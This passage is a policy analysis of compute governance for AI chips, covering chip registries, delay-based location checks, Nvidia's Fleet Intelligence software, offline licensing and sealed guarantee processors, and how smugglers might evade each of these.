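Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed for encrypting phone calls and the Clinton administration announced in 1993. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. Every encrypted call began with a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Investigators with both halves of the chip's key could use that block to recover the call's key and listen in.

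In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found the flaw that made Clipper notorious. The receiving phone used a checksum, a short number calculated from the data, to check that the access field was genuine, but the checksum was only 16 bits long. A caller could try random fields until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average. The encrypted call would then go through normally, but investigators could not decode it.

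The flaw Blaze found in Clipper let the phone's own user escape surveillance and gave no outsider access to anything. People who cite Clipper tend to blur this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, for example, says the flaw "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor". The episode is weak evidence that hackers will exploit a government backdoor, but better evidence that a control can fail against the person holding the device. A smuggler trying to fake a chip's location is in much the same position as that user.

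The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that a location check differs from Clipper, which needed new hardware, was meant for reading private communications and ran on a classified algorithm. A location check could be delivered as a software update and would not reveal what the chip was computing, and companies would keep the data unless they found evidence of diversion. This seems right, but little of it applies to operating licences, which need hardened hardware and someone to hold the keys.

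Clipper also failed commercially. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy says that only one commercial phone ever used it, and that support in the White House and Congress disappeared as the dangers became clear. By 1996 the chip was effectively dead. This supports the case against the designs, because Clipper had the president's backing at first and lost it after its problems came out. If compute governance followed the same course, flaws in the designs caused the loss of political demand. Clipper is only one case, though, and far more people cared about the privacy of their phone calls than care where a data-centre chip is.

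### What the kill-switch exclusion covers

The Chip Security Act did not originally exclude kill switches, although its supporters now cite that exclusion in reply to the security objection. The text introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 would have ordered the Commerce and Defense Departments to study further mechanisms, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If the Commerce secretary judged any of them appropriate, the department would have had to require them within two years. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy exaggerated when it said that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch, since the bill required only a study and left the decision to the secretary, but it was right that the bill opened a path to one.

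By 29 August 2025, about three weeks after Reber's statement, Huizenga's House text included an exclusion. Nothing in the text was to be read as making Commerce require a kill switch, a geofence (which stops a chip working outside a set area), a hardware-based location check or anything that weakened a chip's cybersecurity. The text was still a rough draft, with one deadline given as "??" and a drafter's bracketed question about what record Commerce was supposed to keep.

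That June, Huizenga offered a more polished version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It kept the exclusion, ruled out location checks that required physical hardware changes, and exempted chips inside the United States.

The bill does not quite ban backdoors and kill switches, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says it "explicitly forbids" them. The clause is a rule of construction, meaning that it clarifies for officials and courts what the law does not require. A real ban would state that Commerce may not require a kill switch. Under the June 2026 wording, Commerce keeps all its other powers over exports and could conceivably use one of them to demand a kill switch. It may also require "enhanced" mechanisms after a later assessment, as long as it prioritizes reducing the risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

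Still, the exclusion resolves most of Reber's objection. He was attacking hardwired controls and remote shutdown, and the bill no longer calls for either. The smaller risk that comes with any new software remains, as does the worry about the next step. That worry is reasonable, because Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, plans to propose operating licences next year. Reber's objection also still applies to the older proposals, and it applies in full to the CNAS licence, which was meant to stop chips from running.

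### China's summons and the cost in sales

At the end of July 2025, less than three months after Cotton introduced the Senate bill, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" in its chips. The regulator claimed American AI experts had revealed that the chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nobody has produced evidence of this. *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (MLex, 2025) presented Reber's statement as an attempt to reassure regulators and the public, so the statement had a Chinese audience as well as an American one.

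Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in China never recovered after the United States imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. The chip had brought in billions of dollars a quarter before then, but in November 2025 Nvidia's finance chief told investors that H20 sales for the quarter had been about $50 million.

That collapse can't be blamed on tracking itself, because no American law required a tracker in the H20 and Nvidia denied that it contained one. Beijing also had its own reasons to steer Chinese companies towards Chinese chips, and Nvidia's finance chief blamed geopolitics and growing local competition. But the episode shows that an American debate about tracking can give a rival government an excuse to turn buyers away, even when Congress has passed no tracking law.

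Trade groups make the same prediction for markets outside China but give no figure. The Information Technology Industry Council said in *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published by DQIndia, that a mandate would "create the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American AI and drive away countries that ought to be core customers. TechNet warned that it could conflict with other countries' claims to control their own data. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy said the mechanisms would need extra components, power and processing, although that would apply much less to a software check than to new hardware.

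The Council also conceded that companies might have "valid commercial reasons" to verify where their chips are. It seems to object more to the US government's involvement than to location verification. Buyers may well feel the same way, but none of these groups cites a lost customer or contract.

The measured losses came from blunter tools, such as the H20 licence requirement, which cost Nvidia billions of dollars in lost shipments and write-offs. The June 2026 text does address the worry about sales. Commerce would have to compare foreign chips with American ones every year, and could waive the requirements if they placed an "undue burden" on American competitiveness.

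On this evidence, a location check would probably reduce sales only slightly in the short run, since buyers cannot get chips of the same quality elsewhere. The long-run effect is harder to judge. Ansari cites a game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's innovation, while very loose ones leak. A remote shutdown power would give foreign governments a much stronger reason than a location check to pay for alternatives.

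### Unfinished before January 2025

The history of the Commerce Department's proposals may be better evidence that the designs were flawed than anything Nvidia has said, because the government wanted these measures. On the last full day of his first term, in January 2021, Trump signed an order giving the department 180 days to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers. The department published its proposal three years later, under Biden, and still had not finished the rule when he left office. BIS had not finished its reporting rule for developers either, and no chipmaker is known to have committed to an on-chip governance mechanism by then.

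Many large federal rules take a year or more to go from proposal to final version, since officials have to read the comments, answer them and get other departments to agree. But BIS can move faster. It proposed a rule on Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars in September 2024, the same month as the reporting rule, and published the final version in January 2025.

The bureau can issue export controls without first proposing them. It issued the AI Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which has legal force before the public comments on it, and did the same in November 2026 with its rule on remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster reported that the bureau filed the remote access rule for public inspection only three days before it took effect. The public then had 60 days to comment, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The filing came the week after Huang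 stepped down, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, but officials must have started drafting the rule earlier.

The comparison is imperfect because the cloud and reporting proposals rested on different laws from the export rules, and nobody outside the department knows how long each took to draft. But in their last weeks Biden's officials finished the car rule and the much larger AI Diffusion Rule, and didn't finish the cloud and reporting proposals.

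The delay could mean that the two rules were hard to write. It could equally mean that nobody senior was pushing for them, in which case political demand was already weak under the president who had asked for both. The delay is stronger evidence against the idea that compute governance was going well until January 2025 than against the designs themselves.

Chipmakers' reluctance is open to a similar doubt. A company has little reason to pay for a governance feature before a government requires or rewards it, which is why CNAS had suggested offering firms future access to export markets. Nvidia announced its own location software in December 2025, according to an NBC News report on the Chip Security Act, which was pending at the time. Before then, chipmakers may have lacked pressure to act, at least on location checks.

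### Fewer chips, further apart

Another objection is that controls on computing power become less effective as algorithms improve, even if the chips are perfectly secure and the law is perfectly drafted. Sastry and colleagues had admitted this, and Ansari collects the later work on it.

Rules that apply above a fixed number of operations, like the EU's 10²⁵, are the most vulnerable. Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work Ansari summarises, list several ways to avoid them. A developer can train an existing model further ("fine-tuning"), usually with less than 1% of the original computing power. It can add parameters to a model after training it below the threshold, or let a finished model use more computing power on each answer. It can also train a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and use it to train a smaller model that falls below. This last method, called distillation,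 might avoid a rule about models on the market, but it would not avoid a duty to report every large training run, such as Biden's executive order imposed, because the teacher's training would count.

Puri, also cited by Ansari, warns that lowering the threshold enough to catch small but dangerous models would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business work.

Distributed training weakens a different assumption, that a large training run has to happen in one conspicuous place. Normally the chips in a run exchange results constantly, so they need very fast connections and sit together in one data centre. Newer methods let each site train alone for a while before merging its changes with those from the other sites. INTELLECT-1, a model trained this way, merged them only every 38 minutes. Krys and colleagues report that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across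 continents over ordinary internet connections. They also say it is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the leading ones.

A developer can also hide a run from cloud firms by splitting it between them. RAND researchers calculated that the 5.8 × 10²³ operations used to train BLOOM, an open language model, could have been disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each. Unless the cloud firms shared information, each would see only small customers. Mueller argues that computing for AI is "just distributed computing", so anyone who wanted to govern it would have to control all distributed computing. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and accepts that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

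Mueller's argument is strongest against measures that depend on finding one large cluster or one large customer, including the cluster reports in the executive order and any cloud check based on a customer's usage at a single firm. Spreading a training run over twenty sites makes it harder to detect but does not reduce the number of chips it needs. A chip registry would still list those chips, and a limit on chip sales would still constrain the run.

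Greater efficiency has not led the leading developers to use fewer chips. Ansari cites an estimate by Sastry and colleagues that the computing power behind the leading models has been doubling about every six months. Efficiency mostly helps other developers match what the leaders could do a year or two earlier, so controls on chips delay them, and the delay gets shorter as algorithms improve.

This objection is a weak explanation of what happened in 2025. Commerce gave other reasons for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, and the efficiency problem was already well known when Biden's officials wrote their rules. The objection matters more for hardware that nobody has built. If a programme had begun in January 2025, it would finish between mid-2030 and early 2033, based on CNAS's estimate for development and the one Ansari cites for deployment. By then China may make competitive chips of its own,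 and training may no longer need the clusters that made it visible in 2023.

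## Whether chips could be tracked: registries and location checks

Registries and location checks need less new hardware than almost anything else in the field. Ansari rates both as "near-term", meaning engineers could build them without fundamental research. If even these could not have worked in 2025, the case for blaming the designs would be very strong. Each is much weaker without the other, because a registry records where a chip should be and a location check narrows down where it could be.

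### Keeping a register

The manufacturer would record each chip's identity in a registry entry at the factory. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report that much of the later work builds on, suggested that an entry might include a serial number or other unique identifier, the company that bought the chip, and the site or country where it runs. Sellers would have to report every later sale, so that the entry stayed current until the chip was scrapped. Ansari compares this with how nuclear inspectors account for declared material as it moves between plants.

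Phone networks already run a similar system. Every mobile phone has a unique number, which the network checks against a list of stolen phones before letting the phone connect. An AI chip needs no such check and will run in any building with enough power and cooling, so an owner who doesn't keep the register up to date faces no consequences until someone inspects the chips.

Anyone can copy a serial number from one label to another, but Nvidia also fuses a secret key into each H100 at manufacture, which the chip can use to sign messages. An inspector could send the chip a random message and check the signature, which is much harder to fake than a label.

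Inspectors could not visit every chip, but they could check a small random sample. If 1% of the chips on the register were missing from their declared sites, 299 inspections would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, because the chance that all 299 were in place is 0.99 to the power 299, or just under 5%. That number would be enough whether the register listed 100,000 chips or 5 million. It would take only 29 inspections if 10% of the chips were missing, but 2,995 if 0.1% were.

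An inspection that found no chips missing would also be useful. If inspectors checked 299 chips and found them all, they could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the register was missing. Officials have no comparable measure now. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reported an estimate of 100,000 chips smuggled into China in one year, but the figure could range from tens of thousands to a million, depending on the assumptions.

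The arithmetic assumes a random sample, which would be expensive because 299 chips drawn worldwide could be spread over almost as many buildings. Checking 299 chips in one data centre would be far cheaper but would reveal very little about any other. Smuggled chips are also not spread evenly across owners. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at IAPS, told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. The missing chips therefore probably belong to a few owners, and inspectors who visited only a few large sites could easily miss all of them. Ansari also notes that inspection takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

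Inspectors also have to recognise a fake. American prosecutors have accused people linked to the server maker Super Micro of helping to divert about $2.5 billion of Nvidia-powered servers to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the alleged scheme used dummy server cases, and the real machines went on to China after the inspections. If dummies fooled inspectors half the time, it would take 598 inspections to have the same 95% chance. Inspectors who tested signatures would avoid this problem, because an empty case can't sign a message.

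Nvidia has gone further than sampling in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation. Huang said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of its chips and "counted every one". A careful full count is better than any sample, but it shows where the chips were only on the day of the count, and Nvidia was checking its own customer.

### What a register would miss

A register started now would begin without the chips already in use. Buyers had hundreds of thousands of them when Shavit wrote in 2023, and they have far more now. Many honest owners might enrol their old chips, but some would not bother, and smugglers would stay off the register. For several years, then, a missing registration would not prove that a chip had been smuggled. The gap would shrink as data centres replaced their hardware.

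Resale is a harder problem. The manufacturer knows its first customer, but after that a chip can pass through a server maker, a distributor and several owners. Grunewald told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia, or another third country, usually imports the chips legally. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, also found buyers using research projects as cover, according to Tom's Hardware. The register's entry for a shell company could be accurate on the day of import, but nobody would have a reason to update it afterwards, and inspectors would eventually find an empty office.

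Even so, officials would know which chips had gone missing, who had them last and who had sold them. That might help them find the next shell company before it vanished. The register would work better if sellers also had to identify each buyer's ultimate owner, the same know-your-customer (KYC) problem that cloud firms face.

It is also unclear who would run a register across borders. IAPS left open whether chipmakers or an agency such as BIS should verify chips' locations. BIS can demand records from American exporters and refuse licences for buyers who do not cooperate, but it cannot send inspectors into a Malaysian data centre without Malaysia's consent. A foreign government might also object to an American agency holding a list of every advanced chip in the country, including those its own ministries use. An international body might be more acceptable, but governments would first have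 to agree to create one.

One proposal that Ansari cites would put the register on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can quietly alter, but this would do nothing about entries that were false from the start. Ansari also cites research by Ramli on customs data, which can reveal the intermediary countries that smugglers use to get around export controls. Officials could use this data today without a register, but they could not tell from it which chips were missing.

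An international register would therefore have faced serious trouble even with firm American support, but a national one would have been much easier. BIS could have required exporters of new chips to report every buyer and destination to a single database, using technology no more advanced than a courier company's. It had drafted no such rule by the end of 2025, and engineering difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

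### Timing a reply

GPS is poorly suited to locating chips because its signals often fail to reach equipment inside a data centre and are easy to fake. IAPS cited researchers who faked them with a device that cost about $200, and others who steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything. Internet addresses are also unreliable, since anyone with a VPN can appear to be in another country.

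A delay-based check instead uses the limit that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server at a known place, which researchers call a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Since the number is new each time, nobody can prepare an answer in advance. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond and must travel both ways, so a reply within t milliseconds means the chip is within about 100t km of the server.

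Suppose a company in Singapore buys a chip and declares that it is in a local data centre, and a landmark server elsewhere in the city checks this. If the chip's signed reply arrives 2 milliseconds after the server sends its request, the chip is within 200 km of the server. China is much farther away than that, so the chip passes the check.

If the company ships the chip to Guangzhou in southern China, about 2,600 km away, a reply through fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds. It might take 40, because real cables do not run straight and the equipment along the way adds delay. The server's operator can then conclude only that the chip is within 4,000 km, a circle that includes Guangzhou but also Bangkok, Jakarta, Manila and Singapore itself.

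The check can put an upper limit on the chip's distance but cannot locate it. A fast reply shows that the chip is close, because nobody can make the reply arrive sooner than the signal can travel. A slow reply shows very little, since a congested network or the chip's owner could have delayed it.

That is good enough for Singapore. Sanya, on the Chinese island of Hainan, is a little under 2,000 km away, so a reply within 19 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the mainland. A chip in Singapore or nearby Malaysia should easily reply in time. If a chip repeatedly missed the limit, its owner would have to explain why.

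IAPS worked through a similar case in Japan using real network measurements. A chip in Tokyo, timed from Osaka, had a one-way delay of 4.665 milliseconds, which put it within 933 km of Osaka and ruled out China. For a chip in Shanghai, the delay was 24.24 milliseconds, which put it within 4,848 km. That limit is more than three times the actual distance from Osaka to Shanghai, but officials would still have known to investigate.

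Several servers can narrow the area down, because each one gives a circle and the chip must be where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this method and treats converting delay into distance as one of its main technical difficulties. Internet traffic can take very odd routes. IAPS found that a message from Seoul to Shanghai and back took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. Estimates of a chip's position based on delays like these would be badly wrong, but officials would not need such estimates if they only wanted to know whether a chip could be in China.

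### When honest chips fail

The check is harder to use near China. The forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* applies the check to South Korea. A server in Seoul is about 390 km from China across the Yellow Sea, so a reply must arrive within 3.9 milliseconds to show that the chip is not in China. In mid-2024, a round trip between Microsoft's two South Korean data-centre regions typically took 10 milliseconds, so a chip in one region, timed from the other, would fail the check even though it was still in South Korea.

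The remedy is to put a server close to every large group of chips. In 2024 IAPS thought several dozen servers would be enough for the whole world, with a few for each distant continent and one for each major city or subregion near China and Russia. It expected the system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Its 2025 estimate allowed for far more servers and came to millions of dollars a year, so the 2024 figure, which people still quote, looks too low for a system that would work well near borders.

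The organisers would also have to choose what signal speed to assume. Signals travel at 200 km per millisecond in ordinary fibre, but they can travel at close to 300 over radio and laser links. If the organisers assumed the higher speed, each millisecond of round-trip time would allow for 150 km between server and chip, and no smuggler could pass the check by using a faster link. But more chips in permitted locations would fail. After a moderate amount of testing with real delays, IAPS guessed that they might fail more than half the time. The effect depends heavily on where the server is. In Singapore the time limit would fall from 19 milliseconds to 13, which a local chip could still meet. In Seoul it would fall from 3.9 to 2.6, which would leave very little room for a slow network.

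The forum post suggests also sending the chip's address an ordinary, unsigned ping and subtracting its delay from that of the signed reply. Congestion would affect both, so the difference would show any extra distance to the real chip. This could reduce false alarms, but the owner controls the machine that answers the ordinary ping and could delay its reply. The post acknowledges this and suggests comparing the machine's delay with that of other machines nearby.

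A different approach is to measure how long messages usually take on each route. An undated, unsigned note with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, draws on interviews with seven professors to describe how this might work. The landmark servers would time messages to each other and use the times to estimate the greatest likely distance for a given delay. They would contact each chip about 20 times and keep the fastest reply, since congestion can only add time. Officials would act only if the results looked suspicious for hours or days.

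This makes the estimate more precise but easier to fool, because it assumes that the owner uses the ordinary internet. A private fibre line can be much faster. IAPS estimated that leasing one between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km apart, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which a smuggler with thousands of chips could afford. But a private line could not exceed the basic limit of 100 km per millisecond, which already assumes a perfect cable. Using that limit alone is therefore safer for checking whether a chip in Southeast Asia has gone to China, the question that matters most to export officials.

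The landmark servers need protection too. IAPS cited a study in which an attacker who controlled a third of the servers could shift a chip's apparent position by about 700 km. IAPS was therefore wary of putting servers inside China, although servers there would have made the location estimates more precise.

IAPS expected the check to deter companies that feared getting caught, and to make smuggling more expensive for a government that did not. It compared the check to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through. The comparison seems fair for the resellers and shell companies in the known smuggling cases, which need to look like honest businesses. But a check that some smugglers can evade would be a poor basis for a treaty between rival governments, where the most capable cheats matter most.

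A smuggler's simplest way to evade a location check is to disconnect the chip from the internet or block its reply. A missing reply doesn't prove smuggling, since the chip could be broken, in storage or in an air-gapped data centre. Inspectors also can't notice a missing reply without a registry of the chips that should be replying. Under the unsigned note's proposal, owners would have to report when they resold a chip or took it out of use. Inspectors could then concentrate on chips with unexplained missing replies, which would probably uncover more smuggling than checking a random sample of the whole register.

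### What the tests have measured

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from ordinary computers on the internet. The unsigned note cites Kohls and Diaz (2022), who located machines in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, and a 2024 study by Sheng and colleagues that achieved similar precision in the United States using 450. Neither study used AI chips, and both covered regions with dense, fast networks. The note acknowledges that accuracy still needs testing in the countries that matter.

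Researchers have also demonstrated the check on Nvidia's H100. Transformer reported that the demonstration used servers from Google's Cloud Run service, which suggests that officials could rent landmark servers instead of building them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says that the prototype succeeded but calls it "rudimentary". In late 2025 Nvidia was privately showing customers its own version, and TechInformed reported that it could estimate which country a chip was running in. No accuracy figure appears to be public for either the prototype or Nvidia's version.

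An AI chip might be slower or less predictable than an ordinary computer. According to the unsigned note, most AI chips cannot carry out the exchange alone, so the server's main processor has to relay the messages. Each millisecond this adds widens the circle by 100 km. The forum post includes no test of its assumption that signing would take less than a millisecond.

Nobody has tested the check at global scale, as the trade associations complained in 2025, but that was not clearly a good reason to wait. Physics alone is enough to tell a chip in Singapore from one in Guangzhou, with 24 milliseconds to spare in the example above. A trial with a few hundred chips in Malaysia and Singapore would have shown how often honest owners fail the check, which is the number a regulator most needs. Nvidia or the Commerce Department could have run one in months. No such trial has appeared, and the reason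 seems to be a lack of interest among those who had the chips more than the difficulty of running it.

### Whether the right chip is answering

The location check shows where the chip's key is, and someone with physical access may be able to extract the key from the chip. Another device in Singapore could then use the key to respond to checks while the chip ran in Guangzhou.

This is a design flaw, since political support would not remove it. Exploiting it takes far more skill than relabelling a box, though, and a smuggler would have to do it for every chip. The threat would be much more serious if a government with good laboratories did the work.

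*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposed instead to recognise chips by the small physical differences that manufacturing leaves between any two of them. An H200 contains many processing units that work side by side, and Tee and Happel had these units compete to read and increase a shared counter. Small variations in the hardware affect which unit reaches the counter first, so the order of arrival over many rounds gives each chip a kind of fingerprint.

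Tee and Happel start each race with a random number, called a seed, to stop an owner from recording one fingerprint and replaying it. The seed determines which of a unit's threads takes part in each round and how long that thread waits first, so a different seed gives a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would run the test with many seeds before selling the chip and store the results. Later, a trusted server would send the chip one of these seeds that it had not used before and compare the reply with the stored result.

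To try this out, they rented 24 H200s through an online marketplace and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They treated eight of every ten runs as the manufacturer's records and matched the other two against them. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. When they used two runs and kept the closer match, they got it right every time.

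These are good results for a first attempt, but 24 chips is a very small sample. The margin of error on the perfect score reaches down to 98.5%, and an error rate of 1.5% would mean 1,500 mistakes in a check of 100,000 chips. More chips would also mean more near-identical fingerprints. The test was easier than real use, because each fingerprint only had to be matched to one of 24 known chips, whereas a real server would have to detect when a reply came from an unknown chip. Tee and Happel add that nobody yet knows whether fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, heats up, or is moved or restarted. They also have not shown that fingerprints can withstand imitation by a skilled opponent.

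The timing may be an even bigger obstacle. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and the server would have to subtract that from the total delay to work out the distance. A 1% variation in the run time is 29 milliseconds, which would shift the distance estimate by about 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Guangzhou. To keep the error below 100 km, the run time would have to be predictable to within a millisecond, or about 0.03%.

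Tee and Happel warn that an owner might speed up the calculation, for instance by running the chip faster than its normal rate, and use the time saved to hide a longer journey. But they do not report how much their run times varied. A server could measure distance with a quick signed reply and take the fingerprint separately, but the distance would then depend on the key again. For now the method is more promising as an aid to inspectors, who would be next to the chip and would not need timing accurate to a few milliseconds.

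### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, is the nearest thing to a location check in commercial use, though it is mainly a tool for running data centres. The customer installs a small program on its servers. Nvidia says the program sends readings to an online portal that Nvidia hosts, where the customer can see all its chips. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reported that the readings include power use, heat, memory traffic, how busy each chip is and its physical location. The software can't switch a chip off or change how it behaves.

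Nvidia's method for locating chips looks much like the one IAPS described. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported, before the release, that the software would estimate location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The Vietnamese business site CafeF, in *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, added in December 2026 that the chip's built-in certificate signs all the readings, including the network delay.

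Reports differ on who can see the results. Jacobs wrote that Nvidia can tell if its chips turn up where they are not allowed. Tom's Hardware said that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* says the purpose is to let customers prove their compliance when BIS audits them or Nvidia inspects a site, not to let Nvidia hunt for smugglers by itself. The readings go to a service that Nvidia manages, so Nvidia could presumably look at them. It is unclear when Nvidia would do so, or what would make it contact BIS.

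Fleet Intelligence began as an optional service, and Jacobs thought it unlikely to stop much smuggling because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia now says it will require cloud firms outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to use the software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). At the end of November 2026 the software was monitoring more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the 140,000 that smugglers may have taken to China in 2024 alone. A company that buys chips to smuggle them is unlikely to enrol, and the new requirement would not cover a shell company that does not rent out computing power.

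The software also does less for older chips. According to Nvidia's installation guide, attestation, the step in which a chip proves its identity with its key, works only on the Blackwell generation and newer ones. On the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, the software runs without it. Hopper chips do have a suitable key, since researchers used an H100 for their demonstration, so a missing key can't be the reason. Without attestation, Nvidia has to trust a program on a machine that the owner controls, which is adequate for monitoring temperatures but unreliable for detecting smuggling.

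Even on newer chips, Fleet Intelligence lacks the independence that researchers wanted. In their design, a trusted party would time the replies and compare them with a register of every chip that should answer. Nvidia sells the chips and runs the servers, and it has not tied the software to any public register. Its own sales records could partly replace one, but they would not show resales between customers. According to Martin, Nvidia said when it announced the requirement that it would keep checking customers' sites to make sure the chips were still there, so it does not seem to think the software is enough.

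## Whether chips could measure or limit their own use

A chip in Malaysia could pass every location check and still be training a model that broke an agreed limit. To detect this, an inspector would need to know how much work the chip had done and what the work was for. Researchers have proposed chips that count their own operations, stop when a permission runs out, or keep evidence of what they have trained. Ansari rates the main designs as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but with no working prototype.

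### Counters that chips already have

The cheapest way to measure a chip's use is with the performance counters it already contains. On Nvidia's H100, these record how many operations the chip has carried out, how often it has used its memory, how much data it has exchanged with other chips and how much power it has drawn. Ansari describes a RAND proposal to add logic that would set a maximum for each counter, based on a licence.

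However, software can reach the counters through the chip's firmware, and their designers built them for debugging, not to resist an owner who wanted a false reading. Ansari considers this the weakest metering design against cheating, but suggests using it in the near term for domestic rules, where cloud firms cooperate. The gain seems modest, because a cooperative firm can already use its billing records to calculate an upper limit on the computation performed, by multiplying the hours each chip ran by the chip's top speed. The counters would only make that figure more precise.

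### Permission that runs out

In offline licensing, a version of the operating licence, each licence is a signed message that permits a certain amount of use. The chip doesn't need a constant internet connection, because its owner can collect the licence and pass it to the chip. If the authority stops issuing licences for a smuggled chip, the chip eventually stops working, wherever it is. An "off" command would be much less reliable, since a smuggler could disconnect the chip and shield it from any signal.

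Chipmakers have already used milder versions of the idea. Intel's On Demand product unlocks processor features for paying customers, and Shavit notes that Nvidia used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics processors. In RAND's version of offline licensing, which Ansari summarises, a chip without a valid licence would run at 1% of its normal performance.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed a minimal version of offline licensing that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update. The chip would have to check that its firmware was genuine, block a return to older firmware that lacked the licence check, and have secure memory that kept its contents without power. Public documents suggested that the H100 met these conditions. The paper estimated that existing chips could support offline licensing within a year.

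So something of this kind might have been running by the end of 2025. If Nvidia had started in April 2024, when the paper came out, it might have been selling chips with a licence check by the following spring. Chips it had already sold would have been harder to cover, because their owners would have had to install the update, and smugglers presumably wouldn't have. A firmware check also relies on a few security circuits, and a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip might need to defeat only one of them.

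To remove that weakness, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed building thousands of separate licence checks into each chip. Each check would have its own small circuit, called a security block, which would also do a simple job the chip needs to function, such as adding numbers or routing data.

Each block has an allowance of zero when the chip is switched on. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner. The authority signs the number and returns the signed number as a licence. If the block verifies the signature, it adds a fixed amount to its allowance, and each operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its function and the chip's calculations go wrong. The authority knows how many units it has issued, so the blocks measure the chip's use as well as limit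 it.

The random number prevents the owner from using the same licence twice. It is 128 bits long, so repeats are extremely unlikely. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each renewed their licences twice a day for five years, they would use about 36 trillion numbers, and the chance that the next one matched an earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

The blocks would take up very little of the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. Assuming four transistors per gate, Petrie estimates that a whole block would need under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

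An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The most common tools for editing finished circuits are too coarse for the smallest features on the newest chips. Petrie also proposes putting the security transistors right beside the chip's ordinary ones, so that a mistake could ruin the chip.

The main weakness is that the blocks are spread across the chip with no single barrier around them. Ansari also thinks that 40,000 transistors per block may be too few once designers add circuits to detect tampering and protect secret keys. The point about secret keys does not apply to Petrie's main design, which stores none on the chip. Even if each block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use only 2.5% of an H100's transistors.

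Restarting the chips could be more awkward, because every block loses its allowance when the power goes off. A site with 100,000 chips would need a billion new licences after a power cut. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, in case the network fails, but those would not help a chip that had just lost power. To limit the damage from a stolen signing key, Petrie would require several parties to sign each licence and would use different keys for different batches of chips.

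### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design, known as FlexHEG, in which a single sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor encrypts and signs data from the AI chip, so that outsiders can't read or alter it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a system that wipes the secret keys and, in some versions, blows tiny fuses that disable the chip permanently.

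A security block can only count operations, but a guarantee processor could run programs that check what the operations were for. It might confirm that a developer had trained on a particular set of data, for example, without revealing the data. Guarantee processors could also exchange signed messages to add up the computing power a training run used across thousands of chips, without double-counting. By accounting for everything a chip had done, they could show that it had not run a particular computation. Governments could change the rules by updating the processor's firmware.

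The guarantee processor would need to be fast enough to run these checks. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the processor would need a reliable clock for time-based rules and its own protection in case an attacker got through the enclosure. The paper suggests a certification process like FIPS 140-3, an American standard for devices that store cryptographic keys.

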